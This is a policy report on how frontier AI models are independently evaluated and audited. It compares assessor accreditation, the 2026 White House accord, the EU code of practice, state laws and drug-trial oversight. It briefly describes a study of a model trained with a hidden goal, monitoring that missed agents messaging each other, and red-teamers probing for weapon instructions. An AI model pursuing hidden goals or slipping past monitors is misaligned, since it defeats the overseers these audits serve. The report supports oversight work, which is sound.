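Certification can also miss serious faults. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys. An attacker who had only the public half of a key could work out the secret half. The chips had a high-level Common Criteria certificate, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates of about 750,000 identity cards that used them. The researchers found the flaw without access to Infineon's code, by generating a large number of keys and noticing that they weren't as random as they should have been.

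### "Who audits the AI auditors?"

The White House accord of September 2026 requires independent assessment but doesn't define who is qualified to do it, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap. Two developers could both honor the accord, even if one had a thorough examination and the other had a narrow test by a firm that had helped design the safeguards. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before work begins, independent review of their work, and accreditation "where appropriate".

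Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Schellman also assesses for FedRAMP and the card scheme. If the accord required accreditation, her firm would already know how to get it, while METR would have to learn. Still, she accepts that accountants and auditors aren't automatically qualified to assess models, just as people who understand models aren't automatically qualified to audit.

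Several people on the technical side make similar complaints in interviews for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by the non-profit Fathom. Shea Brown of BABL AI would build accreditation before anything else, because clients can't tell who is able to do the work and end up reading LinkedIn profiles. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that assessors who take fees will never look fully impartial, so someone above them has to keep them honest. Both work for firms that would probably benefit from accreditation, but FedRAMP's experience suggests that Sullivan is right about the fees, and also that putting someone above the assessors isn't enough.

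In the same piece, Rumman Chowdhury says she has to help the client in every engagement define what "good" means. If two evaluators have different definitions, an accreditor can check that each followed its own, but can't determine which got the right answer.

### Candidates for AI

Britain has the most developed official plan. The UK government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two to bring their full benefits. Existing certificates for individuals are hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. UKAS is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard.

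A consortium under BCS, the British professional body for computing, started work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that assessors need, and a map of the information they need from clients. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that all three were under way by September, but that there was still no professional body to set and uphold standards. TechUK, a trade association whose members include companies that build AI, leads the consortium's industry group. The plan is aimed at the whole British market of 524 assurance companies, many of which help businesses check ordinary AI products. A certificate designed for them might show that someone can audit a recruitment tool for bias, but it wouldn't show that they can draw out a frontier model's full capabilities.

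Governments have made more progress on test methods. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes that completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The guidance, *Best Practice*, tells evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test. They should score every model by the same criteria, but they may word the instructions differently for each one to find out the most it can do. If an AI model does the scoring, they should check a representative sample of its scores against human judgement.

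An accreditor could turn much of this advice into requirements, but the advice covers only automatically marked tests that already exist. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much AI helps people, and the interpretation of results. That excludes Active Site's laboratory trial and nearly everything METR has done inside the companies. The network plans to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

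American healthcare already has a private scheme with rules for admitting and removing AI assessors. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) runs it, and *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025) sets out the rules. Assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, have a whistleblower policy, and normally hold an accountant's report on their data security over a period of time. Those that write validation reports must use CHAI's own test frameworks, such as one for software that predicts sepsis. Healthcare assessors have a big advantage over assessors of frontier AI, because they can check a sepsis prediction against what happened to the patient.

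CHAI has mild penalties for assessors that wilfully or negligently break its conflict-of-interest rules. An assessor gets a written warning for the first violation and is removed from the list for three months for the second. After a third, it must wait a year before it can apply again. The customer decides whether CHAI may publish the results, so a developer can commission a test and keep a bad score private.

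Fathom promotes a more ambitious model, in which government would license private "independent verification organisations". The government would set the desired outcomes, such as a low risk that a model helps with a cyberattack. The organisations would write the detailed tests and check developers against them. A developer that passed would get some protection in court if its model later caused harm. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019.

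Verifiers could update their tests much faster than a legislature could. But developers would choose their own verifiers, so the strictest would soon lose customers. The government would have to check how verified models turned out and withdraw licences from lenient verifiers. FedRAMP did this kind of oversight badly. Legal protection might also make it harder for someone harmed by a wrongly verified model to win compensation.

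### The case for waiting

The UK government objects to certifying assessment processes now mainly because doing so could imply a "consensus where it does not exist". Certifying a method also gives evaluators a reason to keep using it after a better one appears, because switching means more paperwork. METR's software tasks went from useful to nearly too easy within a few years. If approval of a new set took six months to a year, as Common Criteria certification does, the tasks might be out of date before anyone could use them. The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Going pro?*, a discussion paper on professionalising the field, in 2025. Computer Weekly reports the institute's view that organisations first need to create shared definitions and practices.

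ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories validate their own methods, so accreditation doesn't have to prevent methods from changing. But validation usually requires a known answer. A chemistry laboratory can check its method on a purchased sample with a certified amount of lead, but there is no equivalent reference for a model's hacking ability.

For some questions, though, an accreditor could make a sample. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. An accreditor could set evaluators a similar exam with a different hidden fault each time, much as FedRAMP tests people on a faulty network. A pass would show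 that an evaluator can find faults that examiners know how to plant, which may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

The other worry is that accreditation would shut out small research groups. Suppose that keeping up the manuals, records and yearly inspections takes three full-time staff. Accenture could easily spare them, but they would be more than 6% of METR's staff, and a university group of four would have one person left to do research. A minimum like FedRAMP's, of two assessments every two years, would also exclude academics who examine a model only when they have a new idea. Academics can find flaws that licensed evaluators miss, as they did when they broke Infineon's keys after a licensed laboratory had missed the flaw.

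An accreditor could limit the damage by assessing evaluators' conduct first and their methods later. It could check whether an evaluator discloses its conflicts of interest, keeps records that others can follow, protects the models it handles, and reports what it wasn't allowed to see. AEF-1 already covers some of this. An accreditor could make these checks without knowing the best way to test for scheming. The assessors of GCC High would have failed the last check if they left their doubts out of their reports.

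It makes sense to require accreditation for an official opinion that banks or regulators will rely on, but requiring it for all access to unreleased models would be a mistake. A developer could then turn away its most inventive critics just for lacking accreditation.

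## What do laws and agreements require of outside evaluation?

Developers can refuse critics access mainly because few laws require them to give it to anyone. In the United States, the broadest commitment to outside assessment is a one-page agreement with no penalty for breaking it. The European Union has a binding law on the most capable models and a voluntary code that sets out how companies can comply, including when to bring in outside evaluators.

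### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The company signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Later documents name SpaceX instead of xAI because Musk's SpaceX owns xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, although both companies train their own models.

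The accord has four layers, most of whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
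3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure the company acts on them.

In the external layer, the outsider measures the company's controls only against the company's own intentions. For example, a developer might intend its monitoring to catch agents that connect to the internet, and an auditor might confirm that it catches 99% of them. If the developer never intended the monitoring to catch agents that send one another messages, the company would pass even if the monitoring ignored them, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack.

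The accord also omits most of what an auditor would need to know before starting. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text sets no testing methods or reporting requirements, in addition to the gaps on qualifications and independence that Avani Desai of Schellman criticised. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky says that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them.

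*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, which appeared in Homeland Security News Wire, compares the accord with the agreements that a US government committee negotiates with companies over foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The writer, who worked on them, objects that the AI companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only when promising to meet regularly. This is slightly unfair, since the accord ends with the companies saying they are committed to the controls and audits. But the rest of the objection holds, because nobody outside a company has the right to check whether it has kept its word.

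An unfavorable audit goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The accord doesn't specify how the committee should do this, or whether the company must delay a release in the meantime. The company also doesn't have to publish the audit, as PYMNTS notes in *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A developer could therefore receive a damning report and release the model a month later without the public learning of any disagreement.

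Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might give it some limited legal force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies. A company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had cleared its model would be an obvious target. Deception would be much harder to prove if the company had hired a friendly auditor with a narrow assignment, because the accord permits that.

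Some signatories had recently asked for more. Nautilus recounts that in mid-September Amodei called for regulation of all American frontier developers, including mandatory third-party auditing, and that Musk replied, "Dario is right." The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported them on 6 December:

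| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is following the accord |

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards they will check. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be auditing its own work. Accountants treat that as a threat to independence, and FedRAMP tries to prevent it by requiring a two-year wait between advising and assessing.

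The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The commitment on the board is also worded more weakly than the others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

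Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors in their offices and may argue that these meet the requirement. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", while the December statement mentions only an auditor. Whoever wrote the statement probably used the words interchangeably, as many people do. But if the White House meant to exclude evaluators, METR's study of one OpenAI training run would probably not be enough, because it doesn't examine whether the company's controls work.

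### The European code

The EU's AI Act is binding and places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means dangers specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

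Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among those that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much more specific than the White House accord. Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the European market, it must carry out a full risk assessment, and both its own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model. The code makes two exceptions.

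One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, a developer that has fully assessed its flagship needn't bring the evaluators back for a smaller, cheaper version if that version scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, introduces no new route to harm and has no known differences that would increase the risk. That is sensible, but the code also lets models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025 serve as references, even though outsiders may never have tested them. This matters little at the frontier, because a new flagship will outscore any of those older models.

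The other exception, which could matter more, lets a company go ahead without outsiders if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the absence of outsiders to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Few organisations can do this work, so an honest search could easily fail. A half-hearted search could also fail if the company offered terms that no good evaluator would accept.

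To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the danger they are testing for, experience of testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect any trade secrets they see. They don't need accreditation. The code suggests three ways a member of an evaluation team could show expertise: a PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a published and well-regarded test, or three years' work in the field.

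To be independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. A small firm that earned half its income from one developer would clearly fail. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, but it is so large that it would probably pass the financial test. The code calls for "suitable conflict of interest policies" but doesn't specify which conflicts disqualify an evaluator.

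### What European evaluators see, and who hears from them

The code's terms of access are more generous than most that evaluators have had so far. Where appropriate, a team should get the model's activations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with relevant training data and earlier test results. The team should also have enough time and computing power. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI.

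Developers also promise not to store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. This keeps test questions from leaking into training data and stops a developer from watching the test as it happens and preparing a rebuttal.

The results go to the AI Office in a "Model Report", which the company must submit before it puts the model on the market. The company must include any available reports from outside evaluators, explain why it chose those evaluators and describe what access they had. It must also supply all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. In the English text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluators are supposed to keep control over publishing their findings, but the company has to pass on their reports only as far as existing confidentiality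 obligations allow. That leaves room for contracts like the one OpenAI published in November 2025, which required OpenAI's written approval before a tester could publish.

The public gets less information, because a company publishes a summary of its Model Report only if, and to the extent that, this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive material.

If the risk is unacceptable, signatories promise not to proceed until they have reduced it, and to withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. But each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The outside evaluator cannot veto the company's decision, and the company only has to tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's input affected it. This still improves on the accord, because a regulator can compare the evaluator's report with the decision that followed.

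The duty to bring in outsiders also depends on a product launch. Under the code, companies must assess risks throughout a model's life, but they can use lighter checks along the way and must complete the full process at least before the model reaches the market. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own researchers might therefore never have to let outsiders test it. Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise during such internal use.

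### The AI Office's own powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, it can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

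An evaluator appointed this way would differ from every other one described so far because the developer wouldn't choose it, couldn't refuse it access without risking a fine, and couldn't stop its findings from reaching someone with the power to act on them. The Commission can use this power when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It is a reserve power, so most models will only ever be assessed by evaluators their developers picked.

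Using it well also takes staff who can judge the answers. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit far more aggressively. They pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no rules to enforce, had attracted technical staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more and hiring faster.

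### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

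SB 53 as enacted doesn't require anyone outside the company to test anything, so a developer could report that it used no outside evaluators and still comply. Nor does the law have rules on who the evaluators should be or what they should see. An early draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement. SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have required such audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

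SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a developer falsely reported that an evaluator had found no serious danger, the evaluator's records would be good evidence against the developer. But a developer that honestly published a terrible result would not violate SB 53 by releasing the model.

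Like California's law, New York's amended RAISE Act is mainly about disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

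Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they interfere with trade between states. Sylvain (2025), in *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, expects this effort to fail. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### Testing by the federal government

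Separately from the accord, Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to set up a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration finished the details in early August. Like the accord, the system is voluntary, and it covers general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, according to Center for American Progress (2026).

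The White House decided to share its AI model evaluation framework only with a select group of companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. There are good reasons to hide the questions in a test for bioweapons knowledge, but it is less clear why the public shouldn't know who does the testing or whether a bad result would delay a release.

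The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a stronger proposal, under which CAISI, the federal testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If three companies submitted models in the same fortnight, each might get less scrutiny than a company that submitted alone. The institute concludes that the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity.

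The proposal also relies on private assessors. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry could. It has a point about independence, since a government tester doesn't need a developer's repeat business. Speed is less certain, because a government institute has to hire from the same small pool of people as METR and the developers, and it usually pays less.

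The instruments differ mostly in who gets to act on a bad result:

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator may see | Who receives the findings | What follows a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer | Not defined | A committee of the developer's board | The company is supposed to fix the problem |
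| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The developer, from qualified independent bodies | Internals, reasoning and a version with few safeguards, as appropriate | The AI Office | The developer promises not to proceed until it judges the risk acceptable |
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers | Binding | The Commission | Whatever model access the Commission requests | The Commission | Possible restriction, recall or fine |
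| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer, if it uses one | Not defined | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | No duty to stop; fines for misleading statements |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | The developer, if it uses one | Not defined | The state and the public receive the developer's disclosures | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules |
| Framework with compulsory CAISI testing | Proposed | The government, for the pre-release test | Depends on the final rules | CAISI | CAISI can't block the release |

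### What a compulsory audit achieved in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use AI tools that help them choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though rejected candidates may then have good evidence for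 a discrimination claim under other laws.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) tested how many employers obeyed. The researchers had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer can conclude that its recruiters make the final decision and that it therefore needs no audit. Outsiders can't see how the recruiters use the score, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

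The city was not finding many violations either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department enforced the law. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Operators at the city's helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

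Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software rejected them. Similarly, someone harmed by a frontier model might not know that an evaluator had missed the danger. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with people who work in bias auditing, adds that auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The accord doesn't resolve either of these problems.

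Frontier developers would find it harder to escape a regulator's notice, though, because they are well known and their models are clearly frontier models. A regulator could check six companies' websites in a morning. The more relevant lesson is that a law can make companies buy audits without making them act on the results. The comptroller's review also shows the value of having a second body repeat the first one's checks, as in Gujarat.

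### Protection for uninvited testers

People the developer never hired find many of the faults in AI models, and they take a legal risk by looking. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon is probably breaking its terms of use, and the company can close their account. The company might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, or under a copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks.

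In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue people who tested its models in good faith and reported faults responsibly. A technical safe harbour would also protect their accounts from being suspended for this work. The technical promise may be more useful in daily work, since account suspensions are common and lawsuits are rare. It is also harder to keep, because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a weapon may type the same question as a criminal who wants that help. The paper suggests that independent bodies could vet researchers in advance.

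American law gives outside evaluators partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But this policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of whether a model is biased, for example, may not count as security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mostly from the companies' control of accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

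The EU code goes further for a limited group of evaluators. After releasing a model, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators mustn't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting faults, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

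These terms are better than many invited evaluators get, since OpenAI can still redact confidential evidence from its assessors' reports. But the company providing access chooses who receives it, using criteria that it publishes. A student who finds a fault through an ordinary account would have a much weaker claim to protection.

Employees who talk to evaluators also lack clear legal protection. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. An OpenAI researcher with evidence of a catastrophic risk would have clearer protection under SB 53 for telling California's attorney general than for telling METR.

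## How does drug development divide testing among outside organisations?

Drug companies, like AI developers, choose most of the outsiders who test their products and usually pay them. But laws and guidelines specify in detail what records these outsiders must keep and who can inspect them, and a tester that cheats can lose its business. The rules for animal studies exist largely because a big laboratory made up results for years.

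### One drug, from the laboratory to approval

Suppose a small American company with 30 employees has invented a pill for migraine. Before it can sell the pill, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the pill is safe and that it works. The company has no animals or patients to test the pill on, so most of the evidence will have to come from other organisations.

The company first hires a specialist laboratory, which gives the pill to animals at several doses and looks for damage. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, puts the cost of an animal experiment at $500,000 to $5 million and the length of this preclinical phase at about 31 months.

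The company then applies to the FDA to test the pill in people, and can normally start after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object. Under the American rules for drug trials, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application*, the company is the "sponsor", which means it starts the study and takes responsibility for it. It can hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to take over some or all of its duties, such as designing the trial, checking on the hospitals and preparing documents for the FDA.

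Doctors at hospitals give the pill to patients. The doctor in charge at each hospital, called the investigator, promises in writing to follow the trial plan, supervise the work personally and report side effects to the sponsor. An ethics board must approve the trial before it begins, and keeps reviewing it to protect the patients.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests for side effects and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 checks this in several hundred to several thousand. In many phase 3 trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the actual drug. A data-monitoring committee of outside experts can review interim results and advise the sponsor to stop if the drug is doing harm. The physician's essay estimates that human trials take about six to seven years in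 total for drugs other than cancer drugs.

Before phase 3, the sponsor can meet the FDA to agree on how to design the trials. Unless important new science emerges, the FDA then presumes that a trial following the agreement is designed well enough to support approval. The two sides can therefore settle what counts as a fair test before either knows the result.

| Organisation | Job | Who chooses it |
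| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Starts the studies, pays for them and answers for them | – |
| Animal laboratory | Tests safety before anyone gives the drug to people | The sponsor |
| CRO | Takes over whatever trial duties the sponsor transfers | The sponsor |
| Hospitals and investigators | Treat the patients and record what happens | The sponsor, or the CRO for it |
| Ethics board | Approves the trial and protects participants | Usually the hospital or the sponsor |
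| Data-monitoring committee | Reviews interim results and advises whether to continue | The sponsor |
| FDA | Allows trials, inspects them and decides on approval | The law |

The FDA is the only organisation in the table that the sponsor has no say in choosing. Drug companies' fees fund much of its work on new drugs, but a company that dislikes a decision can't seek American approval from a more lenient agency. The CRO and the animal laboratory depend on the sponsor for their next contract, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories. Records, inspections and penalties are meant to make their work reliable despite this dependence.

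### Who answers for which duty

A sponsor must transfer duties to a CRO in writing, and any duty the document leaves out stays with the sponsor. Suppose the migraine company's contract has the CRO visit hospitals to check their records but doesn't mention reporting serious side effects to the FDA. The company still has to report them. If a sponsor wants to transfer all its duties, a general statement saying so is enough.

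A contract research organisation (CRO) that fails to carry out a duty it has accepted from a sponsor faces the same regulatory action as the sponsor would. The FDA requires the sponsor's application to name the CRO and list the duties it has taken over, so if side effects go unreported, an inspector can look up who was responsible for reporting them.

The main international guideline on human trials, which covers "good clinical practice", goes further. It is issued by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry. According to the version published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), a sponsor can transfer any of its activities but keeps the ultimate responsibility for patients' safety and the reliability of the data. It has to check that a CRO can do the work, and oversee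 the CRO's subcontractors as well. Bieze (2025) points out in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* that the guideline is only a recommendation in the United States. A sponsor that ignored it would still be taking a risk with the agency that decides whether to approve its drug.

When the FDA proposed guidance on data integrity in 2024, the generic drug industry's trade group and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb asked it to acknowledge that third parties often run and audit the test sites and should share responsibility (Al-Faruque, 2024, *AAM, BMS ask FDA to acknowledge role of third parties*). They have a point, because a CRO that fakes data will also try to hide this from the sponsor. But the sponsor picked the CRO, and it will pick more carefully if it suffers for a bad choice.

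### What happens to a rat's weight

Good laboratory practice (GLP) is a set of binding rules for safety studies that don't involve people. Suppose that, six months into the migraine company's study, a technician weighs a rat on the highest dose and finds that it has lost a fifth of its weight. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* governs what the laboratory does with this number:

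1. Before the study, the sponsor approved a written protocol that fixes the doses, the number of animals, the measurements and the statistical methods. Anyone who changes it must record the reason and sign, so the laboratory can't quietly drop the highest dose because those rats are ill.
2. The technician records the weight straight away, with the date and their initials. If they correct it later, the original number must stay readable and they must give a reason.
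3. A study director, a named scientist with overall responsibility for the study, makes sure that staff follow the protocol, and interprets the results.
4. A quality-assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work as it goes on and checks the final report against the raw data. It signs a statement with the dates of its inspections, which goes into the report.
5. The laboratory archives the raw data, where FDA inspectors can read and copy them. If it refuses an inspection, the FDA won't consider the study.

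The quality-assurance unit's own findings are exempt from these inspections. Under the ICH guideline, regulators should similarly not routinely request sponsors' audit reports, to preserve the audits' independence and value. People probably write more frankly about their colleagues' mistakes if a regulator won't read what they write. FedRAMP's assessors similarly gave private warnings about Microsoft's cloud, but the important difference is that an FDA inspector can still see the raw data and find the problem independently.

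The FDA can disqualify a laboratory for breaking the rules if the violations damaged the validity of its studies and milder measures have failed or would probably fail. The FDA can then presume that the laboratory's other studies, including earlier ones, are also unacceptable, and reconsider drugs it has already approved. A sponsor also can't quietly drop a laboratory over unwelcome findings, because if it removes one from a study that is part of an application, it must tell the FDA and explain why within 15 working days. It may still have to submit the results.

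But the quality-assurance staff usually work for the laboratory, which needs customers. ENSSER, a European network of scientists that criticises industry-funded testing, sees this as a conflict of interest. It also points out that GLP doesn't guarantee the scientific quality of a study. A laboratory can keep perfect records of a study that used too few animals, or a species that doesn't react to the drug as people do, so the FDA still has to judge whether the study was worth doing.

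### Checking hospitals and publishing plans

In human trials, monitors do much of the checking. They work for the sponsor or the CRO and do not treat the patients. They compare the trial data with the hospital's own records, on site or remotely. Statisticians can also compare hospitals with one another to find suspicious results. For example, a report that every patient at one hospital had exactly four migraines a month should prompt a visit. A sponsor that finds an investigator breaking the rules must either correct the problem promptly or stop supplying the drug and tell the FDA. If the sponsor decides that the drug poses an unreasonable risk, it must end the affected studies within five working days.

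The guideline leaves some protections to the sponsor's judgement. For example, a sponsor "may consider" setting up a data-monitoring committee, and it appoints the members. But the guideline expects such committees to manage conflicts of interest, follow written procedures and document their decisions.

Trial registration lets outsiders check some things for themselves. A 2007 American law requires sponsors to register most trials beyond phase 1 on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and normally to post the results within a year of finishing. If the migraine company registers a trial that will count migraine days over 12 weeks, anyone can see if it later publishes only pain scores at four weeks, or nothing at all. But enforcement has been weak. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials that were due, although companies did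 better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

### Accepting another country's tests

If the company also wants to sell its pill in Japan, repeating the animal studies there would be wasteful. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a system to prevent this. Participating countries must accept the data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and GLP principles, a national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory, and that programme has passed an evaluation by the OECD.

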